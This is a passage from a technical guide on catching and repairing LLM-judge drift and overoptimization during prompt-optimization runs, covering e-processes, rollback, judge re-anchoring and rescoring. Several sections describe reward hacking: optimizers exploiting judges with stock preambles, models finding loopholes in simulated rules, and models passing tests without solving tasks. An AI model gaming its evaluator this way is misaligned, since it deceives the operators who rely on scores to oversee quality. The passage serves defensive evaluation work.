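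That update replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the average score on each criterion by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. How often the e-process detected it depended on the anchors:

| Anchors | Rescored one per | Detected, responses | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 8 items | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 5 items | 100% | 83% |

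With 900 items left after the change, these settings allowed about 45, 112 and 180 rescorings, so much of the improvement may come from having more data. At the largest setting, the median delay was 498 items for the responses and 555 for the summaries, or about 100 and 111 rescored anchors. An optimization run could rescore that many anchors every round, and would then often detect an update like this in the round where it happened.

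The update could not test the three-way rule, because the system monitor detects only falling scores and the updated judge was more lenient. Li therefore also gave the original judge a stricter prompt. With a guard window of 50 items, the rule misclassified the judge change as a product decline in 29 of 120 response streams and 5 of 120 summary streams. With a window of 300, the errors fell to 10 and 0. The longer window did not weaken detection of real product declines, but it delayed the verdict.

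The rule failed when there were too few anchors. In a test with a larger artificial change in the judge, 50 anchors rescored once per 20 items usually detected the change later than the system monitor did, and the rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 response streams where only the judge had changed.

The product may have changed even when the verdict is "judge". The rule is designed to return "judge" if both have changed, because a judge that has changed can't be used to draw conclusions about quality. The system monitor also missed 17 of 60 real declines in the response streams, even with 200 anchors.

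### Running the test on fresh samples

The system monitor in Li's design would not protect an optimization run, because it treats the strong judge's scores as the truth, and a run that learns to exploit that judge raises those scores. Anchors can't reveal the exploitation either, so Li's rule would return "none". To catch overoptimization, human ratings of fresh samples have to replace the strong judge's scores. The procedure below adapts Li's method in this way. The adaptation is not a result of the paper, and no published experiment has tested it.

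For pass-or-fail verdicts, the operator can record d = 1 for each false pass, −1 for each output that the judge fails and people accept, and 0 for each agreement. The average of d over a round is the amount by which the judge inflates the pass rate. The wealth then changes by this factor after each rating:

factor = 1 + λ × (d − c)

Here c is the largest inflation the operator will tolerate. Suppose the judge inflated the pass rate by 5 points in the first round and the operator tolerates up to 10, so c is 0.10. With λ at 0.5, a false pass multiplies the wealth by 1.45, an agreement by 0.95 and a false fail by 0.45. If a later round has 30% false passes and 5% false fails, the inflation is 25 points, and the wealth typically reaches $20 after about 80 ratings. Two checks of 60 ratings each would often be enough. For graded scores, the operator can use the difference between the judge's score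 and the human rating, divided by the length of the scale.

The test suits an optimization run because it can combine ratings from successive rounds even though the candidates keep changing. Its guarantee requires only that the average of d is at most c in every round. But rounds in which the judge does well reduce the wealth, as in the agreement example.

The operator must choose each bet before seeing the rating it applies to. The sample must be random, and if people rate a larger share of some groups of outputs than of others, each d needs a weight. The value of c must also allow for error in the baseline. With 100 first-round ratings, an estimated inflation of 5 points is uncertain by about 7.5 points either way. If the true starting inflation was already above 10 points, the process can raise an alarm even if nothing has changed. Li's system monitor allows 0.05 on its 0-to-1 scale for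 this kind of error.

The guard window is unnecessary because the operator can pause an optimization run. When the fresh-sample test raises an alarm, the operator can rescore all the anchors before deciding what caused it.

### An e-process inside a prompt search

The closest published evidence is from *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), which used an e-process to decide whether a prompt search should adopt each new prompt. Small Qwen2.5 models answered math and science questions with known answers, so neither people nor a judge scored the answers. The models answered the same questions with the old and new prompts, and the test counted only questions that exactly one prompt got right. Each win for the new prompt multiplied its wealth, a running measure of the evidence for it, by 1.5, and each loss multiplied it by 0.5. The search adopted the new prompt when its wealth reached 20, which takes at least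 eight straight wins, or ten wins if there is one loss.

In one experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and the proposed edits offered no large real gain. The usual rule, which adopts any prompt that scores higher on 40 questions, made 13 to 21 changes per run on the math questions, and 72% to 100% of those changes brought no improvement on a separate set of 120 questions. The weakest model ended 4.9 points less accurate than it began. The e-process adopted fewer than one change per run on average. In another experiment, with one large improvement hidden among the proposals, it adopted only that improvement.

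A paired test with a fixed number of questions also worked well when the gain was obvious, so much of the benefit came from simply requiring real evidence. When the hidden gain was smaller, the e-process's caution held the accuracy increase to 14 points, compared with 18 under the usual rule, although 17% of the usual rule's changes were false. The 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless prompts could adopt up to five on average.

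The same test works when people choose the better of two answers. If they prefer the new prompt's answer 70% of the time, ZayxShawn's bet typically reaches 20 after about 40 comparisons. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the bet tends to shrink, and the operator will usually reject a better prompt. Multiplying by 1.2 and 0.8 instead would detect the 60% preference, but only after about 150 comparisons.

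### What to do after an alarm

The operator first pauses the run and keeps every candidate it has produced. The operator then uses the anchors and some repeat ratings to check whether the judge or the raters have changed.

The next step is to rate more outputs. With a fixed-size test, the operator should draw a new sample, because the one that set off the alarm probably exaggerates the drop. If a second independent sample must confirm the drop, a 5% false-alarm rate falls to 0.25%, ignoring any error in a baseline both samples share. But if each sample has an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, both will detect it only 64% of the time. With an e-process, the operator can keep adding ratings to the same sequence, although the average agreement at the moment of the alarm probably exaggerates the drop too. In the worked sequence, agreement was 45% when the wealth passed $20, and the true rate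 could easily be higher.

A judge can overstate the gain from a prompt that really is better, so a fall in agreement alone is not enough reason to abandon a candidate. The operator should compare people's ratings of the current candidate with their ratings of the last one that passed a check. If the current one is better, the operator can keep it and pause the run until the judge is fixed. If not, the operator should roll back to the last round whose human-rated quality held. Signals that need no new human ratings, such as the screened judges in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study or the log-probability gap in the medical training runs, can trigger this comparison but not replace it.

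*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) develops an e-process that classifies an update as improved, worsened or within a tolerance. The chance of a wrong verdict stays below a chosen limit no matter when labeling stops. The method uses a judge's predictions to pick which questions people label next.

A common rule for choosing which questions to label minimizes the variance of the estimate, so it rarely picks those on which the judge is confident. Zhou, Xie and Liu show that this can work poorly in a sequential test, because one surprising label on a rarely picked question would move the estimate so far that every bet has to stay small, even if no such label appears. Their method therefore labels each question at least in proportion to how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction. In their experiments it needed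 fewer labels than every alternative, while the variance rule needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. None of the experiments involved candidates optimized against the judge, but the extra labels would expose false passes that the judge is confident in.

The method needs no label when both versions give the same final answer. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) also tries to avoid paying for labels that carry no information about an update. Two prompts rarely produce identical essays or advice, so this will save little on free-text tasks.

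Rolling back usually means losing some rounds. If round 8 passed its check and round 16 failed, the best candidate may come from a round in between. The operator can have people rate round 12, and then round 10 or 14 depending on the result. With 60 ratings per check, this search will detect only large differences.

The comparison should also include a fixed reference, such as the first round or the best-rated one. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* warns that a series of small decreases, each within the tolerance, can add up to a large one. Five successive losses of 3 points would each pass a 5-point limit but together leave the candidate 15 points worse.

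Ending the run makes sense if people's ratings have not improved over two successive checks, if the alarm returns soon after the operator has corrected the judge, or if the remaining budget can't cover both a correction and another check.

### New ratings for the final candidate

If people's ratings decide which round to keep, those ratings overstate that round's quality, for the same reason that a winning candidate's judge scores do. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate this effect for a loop in which no candidate is better than the starting point. If the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the candidate with the highest of 100 scores appears 2.51σ better on average.

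Human checks involve fewer candidates, but the effect is still noticeable. Suppose six rounds have the same true pass rate of 85% and people rate 100 outputs from each. Each measured pass rate has a standard error of 3.6 points. The highest of the six will be about 4.5 points too high on average, so an operator who reports it as the final quality will probably disappoint users.

An unbiased report on the chosen candidate needs ratings of a random sample of its outputs, drawn after the choice and on questions that played no part in it. If the operator switches to another candidate because those ratings are disappointing, the ratings have become selection data too, and the new choice needs its own sample. The operator should therefore not use the ratings set aside for the final candidate until the choice is final.

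New questions don't help if the raters share the judge's bias. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's analysis, the audit overstates the true gain by the increase in the judge's bias during the run, multiplied by the fraction of that bias the auditors share. If longer answers alone raise the judge's scores by 10 points during the run, and length sways the auditors half as much as the judge, the audited gain will be 5 points too high. Auditors who rate against a specific standard, such as whether the legal conclusion is correct, are less affected by this than those who give an overall impression.

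Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. They found that 60% reported results on tasks not used in selection, and only 22% audited two or more complete reruns of the loop.

An operator who can't get new questions for every decision can reuse old ones but limit the feedback the run gets from them. REUSE, the method in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), gives the search only the decision to accept or reject each candidate, not its score. It also splits the allowed error rate across every possible history of these decisions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that false promotions in live experiments fell from up to 20.7% under existing methods to zero under REUSE.

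The final sample doesn't need a fixed size either. Gao, Hu and colleagues construct a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with, say, a 95% probability that all of them contain the true average. The operator can keep collecting ratings and stop once the interval is narrow enough. The method assumes one unchanging population, and a single candidate's outputs on a fixed mix of questions fit that assumption.

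### Stopping too early and stopping too late

The curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to their reward-model experiments suggest that stopping slightly too early or slightly too late loses about the same amount of improvement, but that a run which goes far past the peak can lose the whole gain. A late stop does much less harm than those curves suggest if the operator has saved earlier candidates. An operator who has human ratings for a good saved version loses only the computing time and ratings spent after it. The loss is harder to undo if the operator has already deployed a bad candidate, or if people never rated a version near the peak. After a false alarm, an operator who resumes the run loses some time and pays for extra ratings. At $5 an item, confirming an alarm on 100 items costs $500. An operator who ends the run instead loses all the improvement that was still to come.

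It therefore makes sense to pause on weak evidence but demand stronger evidence before rolling back or ending the run. Suppose agreement falls by 10 points in half of all runs, and each run has one check of about 90 ratings against a fixed threshold. In 100 runs, a 5% false-alarm rate causes two or three needless pauses and misses ten real drops. A 20% rate causes ten needless pauses and misses about three real drops, so each additional drop caught adds roughly one needless pause.

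An e-process can serve both purposes. The operator could pause the run and buy more ratings when the wealth reaches $5, then roll back if it reaches $20. If nothing has changed, the wealth reaches $5 in at most 20% of runs. The extra ratings count toward the same process, because the operator may add data at any time for any reason. In the worked sequence, the pause would have come at the fifth rating, six ratings before the alarm. If each rating takes an expert an hour, pauses cost more, so a higher first threshold is reasonable.

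## Re-anchoring the judge and resuming the run

Re-anchoring means changing the judge, or the correction applied to its scores, so that it matches new human ratings. A corrected estimate can fix a reported average without changing the judge, but the run would still choose among candidates by the judge's raw scores. If the judge ranks candidates wrongly, the operator has to repair it before the run resumes. The steps are:

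1. Find out why the judge and the raters disagree.
2. Collect ratings of outputs the judge got wrong, and of similar outputs it got right.
3. Change the judge's inputs, scale, prompt, examples or model.
4. Test the new judge on ratings that played no part in the change.
5. Rescore the saved candidates with the new judge.
6. Resume from a candidate that people rated well.

No published study appears to apply all six steps to an optimization run with human raters. Most of the evidence comes from judges of deployed systems and from reinforcement learning with retrained reward models.

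### Finding out what to repair

Some of the judge's faults can be fixed without new human ratings. If the judge overrates a late candidate only because it has read the run's history, scoring every output in a fresh conversation fixes the problem. If the judge can't see a requirement that the outputs must meet, it needs access to that requirement before rewording its prompt can help.

*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for missing information, developed at Meta for judges of code changes written by AI agents. A second model, the teacher, reads what the judge reads and is also told the outcome, such as whether the change passed its tests. It then either explains the outcome from that material or abstains. When the judge's material left out the reference solution, the teacher abstained on 12 of 13 failed changes and on none of the 72 successful ones. Engineers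 who saw only the code change and its description did no better than the judge. Of 25 failures on which the teacher had abstained, one team missed 23 and another 22.

An operator could run the same test with the raters' verdicts as the outcomes. If the teacher can't explain most of the rejections, the judge needs better inputs rather than a better prompt.

If the anchors show that the judge model has changed, the repair depends on how it changed. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on anchors of varied quality, before the new version scores anything important. If more than half of the anchors get the same score, the operator should not use the new version. If the two versions agree less on how to rank the anchors than each version agrees with itself when it scores them twice, the operator should rescore everything or stay with the old version. If only the overall level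 of the scores has shifted, and more than 10% of verdicts flip at the pass mark, adjusting the scale is enough. Zhang and Yang set these thresholds by convention after seeing much of their data, and have tested them independently on only two pairs of commercial models.

If the anchors are steady but agreement on fresh samples has fallen, the operator needs new ratings.

### Collecting ratings for the repair

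The human ratings that triggered and confirmed the alarm are a natural starting point for re-anchoring the judge. They come from the current stage of the run, and false passes among the newly accepted outputs show which of the judge's errors the optimization is exploiting.

Each disagreement needs rechecking before it is used to correct the judge, because the rater may be wrong. In one of Wahi's loops, a bug in the software that imported human labels marked some non-compliant contracts as compliant, and the optimizer deleted correct tax rules from the prompt to agree with the bad labels. A judge tuned to mistaken ratings would go wrong in the same way. Rechecking only the disagreements is acceptable when correcting the judge, though it would bias a measurement of agreement in the judge's favor.

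A repair set of only false passes could teach the judge to reject too much. To prevent this, AutoRefine requires its edits to pair every new reason to fail an output with a reason to pass one. Balanced worked examples are also the safer choice. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and varied only the judge's examples. Examples skewed toward acceptance raised the measured accuracy of the answers by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, without improving agreement with people. Examples skewed equally toward rejection did no such harm, but the study tried only one such set per benchmark.

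The repair set should also include outputs from earlier rounds, because the new judge will have to score old candidates as well as new ones and may get worse at scoring the old ones.

Small sets of human scores can be enough for simple repairs. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that calibrating on 30 to 100 human-scored essays gave most of the error reduction that calibration could achieve. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), adding examples drawn from 20 rated answers raised a judge's alignment with people from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The judge was tested on only 10 other answers, so the gain is uncertain.

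### Changing the judge

The easiest change is a new pass mark, which can correct a judge that is too lenient or too strict by a constant amount but can't change how it ranks outputs. Shahidi and colleagues had a judge score code changes on five weighted checks and compared its verdicts with test results. On 85 held-out tasks, 13 of them failures, its agreement was 0.36 on Scott's π, a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa. The best possible pass mark, chosen using the results of those same tasks, would have raised agreement to 0.42, while rewriting the prompt raised it to 0.60.

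AutoRefine rewrites the prompt in a loop. The judge scores the training tasks, then a strong model reads each disagreement alongside the judge's reasoning and the true outcome, and proposes edits. A second call applies the edits under a length limit. After at most five iterations, a separate validation set is used to pick the final prompt. In this experiment, the judge caught 64% of the failures with the new prompt, up from 50%, and passed 95% of the good changes, up from 89%.

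Shahidi and colleagues then recalibrated the judge of an agent already in use at Meta, with 125 training examples labeled by whether each change was merged or abandoned. On 17 held-out changes, π rose from 0.16 to 0.51, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.00 to 0.74. On a set of 43 recent changes, 26 of which had helped to choose the prompt, the new judge accepted 18 of the 20 merged changes, up from 12, and rejected 12 of the 23 abandoned ones, up from 11.

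Nearly all of that improvement came from the judge accepting more good work, which is what the team wanted. The same repair would do little to protect an optimization run, because the judge still passed 11 of 23 bad changes. The operator should therefore check false passes separately when deciding whether a repair has worked.

Rewriting the rubric can also fail to improve the judge. Wahi's judge rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. Over four rounds, Wahi tightened the score definitions, capped the scores of repositories with known defects and told the judge to verify its reasoning. None of these changes raised exact agreement with the reference scores above the original 46.3%. In the sixth version, Wahi left the rubric unchanged but had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after. Agreement rose to 51.9%, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points.

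According to Wahi, a judge that gives its score first then writes reasons to justify it. Asking for the reasons first is free and worth trying early, but the evidence is thin. Exact matches on repositories rose from 25 under the original prompt to 28, with one run of each version, and senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 repositories.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer repair, which took about 50 revisions of the judge's prompt. The judge accepted or rejected short moral reflections that a model had written about web documents. An AI agent proposed edits to the prompt, and the researchers inspected them. The judge's kappa with the human reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55, but the same prompt could give kappas about 0.13 apart on different runs, more than two thirds of the gain.

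Six of the authors produced the human evidence, 120 reviews of 83 reflections, with a quarter of the documents held out. Minder and colleagues call the figures illustrative because the reviews and guidelines were still changing during the tuning. To handle the noise, they tested one change at a time and ignored small movements in kappa. They also rejected edits that led the judge to the right score for the wrong reason, even though a program that maximizes kappa would have kept them.

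They then froze the judge, and an agent used the judge's scores to find failures and rewrote the prompts of the models that wrote the reflections. This stage did not use the human reviews. Optimization of this kind can move outputs away from those on which people had checked the judge.

### Which repair method, and when

Kleinkop and colleagues made the broadest comparison of repair methods in *PromptOps*. Two judges rated 500 turns of online-shopping conversations from 1 to 5, and each turn's reference score was the average of three human ratings. The researchers updated the judge's prompt at turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using five methods alone and in combination. These methods rewrote the scoring rubric, revised the whole prompt, added rules or chose worked examples. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of conversations. The table shows the judge's median average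 error, in points, for four of the setups on one type of stream.

| Judge and method | Before the shift | Just after | After the next update | Final stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rewritten rubric | 0.36 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, revised prompt, then new examples | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, new examples only | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 4, new rules and examples | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

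Across three types of stream, all 12 setups in this experiment lost some of their advantage over the original prompt just after the shift. All 12 were ahead of it again by the end, but most had a smaller advantage than before the shift.

Rewriting the rubric gave the lowest error in the table before the shift and the highest after it. The first update after the shift made the rubric worse still, with about twice the error of the original prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the rubric had become too specialized to the earlier conversations. Their default way of choosing data may also have contributed, because each update tested its new prompts on the records the previous update had learned from, and at turn 265 all of those records came from before the shift. An operator should choose between repaired judges using ratings collected after the drop.

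No method was best for both judges. With GPT-5.4-nano, revising the prompt and then choosing examples had the lowest median error on the shifted streams. With Gemma 4, the best method was SIMBA, which adds rules and examples. Of 23 configurations, only two were among the best trade-offs between error and token cost for both judges, and some of the most expensive were no better than cheaper ones. Each condition ran only three times, so the rankings are uncertain. An operator would do better to compare two or three methods on held-out ratings than to rely on published rankings.

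Quick repairs helped in a smaller test with one judge and one type of stream. The researchers replaced the fixed schedule with a trigger that updated the prompt whenever the average error over recent turns reached a limit. The most sensitive trigger, which watched the last 20 turns, cut the overall error from 0.59 to 0.49 for one method and from 0.53 to 0.47 for another. The least sensitive trigger did slightly worse than the schedule for the second method. Errors were similar by the end of the stream, so quick repairs mainly reduced the errors made before then. In an optimization run, the harm from a slow repair would include any bad candidates adopted before it.

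An operator with 60 ratings per check has far less to learn from than these judges did, and a trigger based on 20 ratings would often fire by chance.

Replacing the judge with a newer or larger model is another option, but it does not reliably improve accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax models, on four datasets. Of the upgrades from one size or release to the next, only the one from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a robust gain in accuracy.

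### Testing the repair on unused ratings

A prompt rewritten to match a set of ratings will usually match those ratings better than new ones. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers tuned DeepSeek V4 Pro's judge prompt on 540 items they had labeled themselves. DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350 on 108 held-out items. A Kimi model held steady at 0.71 and became the main judge.

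Wahi's judge seems to have had a similar problem, since its agreement fell from 80% on the tuning subset to 52% on the full suite. The full suite includes the subset, so agreement on the remaining repositories must have been lower still. It was about 41% if the subset had 15 repositories and about 45% if it had ten; Wahi gives both sizes in different passages.

*JET* (2026) avoids this by splitting the labeled cases three ways. The first part is for guiding the rewriting, the second for picking the best version, and the third only for reporting the result. The judge is then frozen. The second part can't also be used for reporting, because the selection would bias the result.

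By the earlier sample-size formula, an operator needs about 50 unused ratings to confirm that a repair has raised agreement from 70% to 85%, treating the 70% as a fixed threshold. Those ratings should be a random sample of the current round, because a sample chosen for its errors would be a poor measure of the judge's overall accuracy.

It also helps to test the repaired judge on the decision the old judge got wrong. If the old judge ranked the round-8 prompt above the round-4 prompt and people ranked them the other way, a repaired judge that still ranks round 8 higher is not ready, no matter how much its average agreement with people has improved.

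Another model's approval cannot replace this test. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes repairs to tests that AI models had learned to pass without solving the task. A model judge approved seven of the repairs, but only one held up when the researchers ran the new tests.

### Rescoring the earlier candidates

Repairing the judge, like a provider's update, means its old scores can't be compared with its new ones, so the operator has to rescore every saved candidate that might still win. In Zhang and Yang's experiments, replacing a judge with its successor changed 37% to 59% of the top-ranked 30% of research proposals. Some of that change was noise, because the selection also changes when the same judge scores everything twice. The new versions accounted for 12, 35 and 14 percentage points of the change in the three model families.

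Converting the old scores with a formula instead of rescoring doesn't work well. A straight-line conversion fitted on a whole pool of 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed. One new judge was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, which no uniform shift can reproduce.

Rescoring is cheap if the operator has kept the outputs. At the earlier price of about 31 cents for 200 anchor items, rescoring all 960 answers of one candidate would cost about $1.50. Rescoring is also cheap for a pool of prompts like the one GEPA keeps, where a prompt could survive unfairly because of an old score.

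However, the new judge may be unreliable on old candidates. Shahidi and colleagues also tested their recalibrated judge on 16 changes from earlier versions of the agent's workflow. The previous judge had a π of 0.50 on these changes, while the new one had −0.02, no better than chance. Sixteen items are weak evidence, but the result fits how the judge was trained. If people have already rated a candidate, their ratings should outweigh the new judge's score. Otherwise, a few human ratings of early outputs will show whether the new judge can assess them.

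### Where to resume

The best evidence on restarting comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated a cycle of labeling, retraining and optimizing four times. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. In each round, the latest version of the language model wrote two answers to each of up to 1,000 instructions, and this reward model chose the better one. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on those choices and optimized a language model with 410 million parameters against it.

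Retraining reduced overoptimization. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, but with retrained reward models it stayed positive at the same distance. The gains shrank after three rounds, much as the refresh formula predicts. A small amount of overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design.

Training each new reward model on all the labels so far worked better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample of old and new ones. Part of this advantage may come simply from having more data, which usually makes a reward model harder to exploit, but the result still supports keeping old ratings in the repair set. Averaging the successive reward models worked less well than training one model on all the labels, although some ways of combining larger reward models came close.

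Restarting from the original model in every round was the most robust choice, though it discards any gains from earlier rounds. Continuing from the latest optimized model failed badly. The model overoptimized in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of the optimized model and the model it was optimized from improved results on average but did not fix the worst runs.

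Prompts are easier to recover than trained models because an operator can read them. If the run has added a stock preamble, the operator can delete it and have people rate the result. A sensible default is therefore to resume from the candidate that the rollback restored and carry over later edits only if people's ratings support them. Returning to the original prompt makes sense if the drop began in the first rounds or if nobody can tell which edits exploited the judge.

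*Maco-RL* (2026) describes a repair made during a training run. Lenient grading by a language model had contributed to repeated collapses in the reward on one group of tasks. The researchers tightened the checks, shortened the task limits and gave zero reward for malformed tool calls. Training was then stable from step 170 to step 270. They made all the changes together, so the result does not show how much the stricter checks contributed.

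A resumed run needs a new baseline because the repaired judge has its own error rates. An e-process should restart at 1 with a new tolerance. The first check should come after only one or two rounds, because the optimizer will now be searching for weaknesses in a judge it has not been run against before.

### Does each repair create a new target?

Optimization may exploit the repaired judge too. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) compares this to whack-a-mole, because each fix tends to lead to new gaming in some respect that nobody was monitoring.

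*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) supports the objection with experiments in which a model exploited simulated rules, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, and the loopholes it found were patched. Over 100 rounds in five environments, the best scores came early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many patches addressed only an exploit's wording, so later exploits often used the same mechanism while appearing to comply with the patch.

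Changes to a judge's prompt should address the reason for a false pass. Telling Wahi's judge to ignore the stock preamble would likely lead to a different one. If the judge had to find the actual defect in the document and check the explanation against it, it would be harder to pass with any fixed text.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the limits of such repairs. Its system writes medical tasks and scoring rubrics for training a model. Before training, an adversary model reads each rubric and writes a useless answer that meets as many criteria as possible. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't score at least 0.20 higher, the system adds criteria that separate the two answers. A typical repair replaced credit for mentioning that an injury could have serious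 consequences with credit for correctly stating one of them.

In 247 of 293 cases, the adversary beat the repaired rubric with a different exploit, but the exploits became less effective. Across 2,796 tasks, repair cut the useless answer's average lead over the honest one from 0.43 to 0.01. The share of tasks on which the honest answer scored higher rose from 0.1% to 33%, though it won by the full 0.20 on only 22%.

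The repairs also helped the trained model. On 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians, adding the adversary to a system that improved its task-writing instructions raised the score from 0.506 to 0.533. A language model graded both versions. The adversary had only a few attempts at each rubric, whereas an optimization run may have thousands.

So a repair can be worthwhile even if the judge remains exploitable. It only has to last until the next check, and the run keeps any real gains made before then. Not every loop exploits its judge quickly, either. In a small test with six rounds of revision, Zhang and Yang found no moderate or large gains that were specific to the judge guiding the revisions. They scored each version without the history of earlier rounds, which removes one known cause of inflation.

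*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues that the judge should change continuously along with whatever it scores. It reports that a model trained with new criteria for each set of answers now serves all the traffic of WeChat Search's AI answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, accepts that such updating reduces reward hacking but warns that the model and its evaluator can settle together into a form that is harder to detect. The scores would still look healthy, but people rating outputs from outside the loop could detect the problem if they don't share the judge's bias.

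That independence weakens with each repair, because ratings used to rewrite the judge also shape what the run optimizes. Each repair therefore needs new ratings for the test that follows, so the budget limits the number of repairs. In the uneven 600-item schedule described earlier, an alarm at round 8 comes after 280 items, and confirming it uses the reserve of 100. The remaining 220 cover only the check at round 16 and the final evaluation, so the repair has to use the 160 items from the alarm and its confirmation, with about 50 of the confirming items kept unread for the test. A second repair would have to take its ratings from the final evaluation, so a second alarm is a good reason to end the run.
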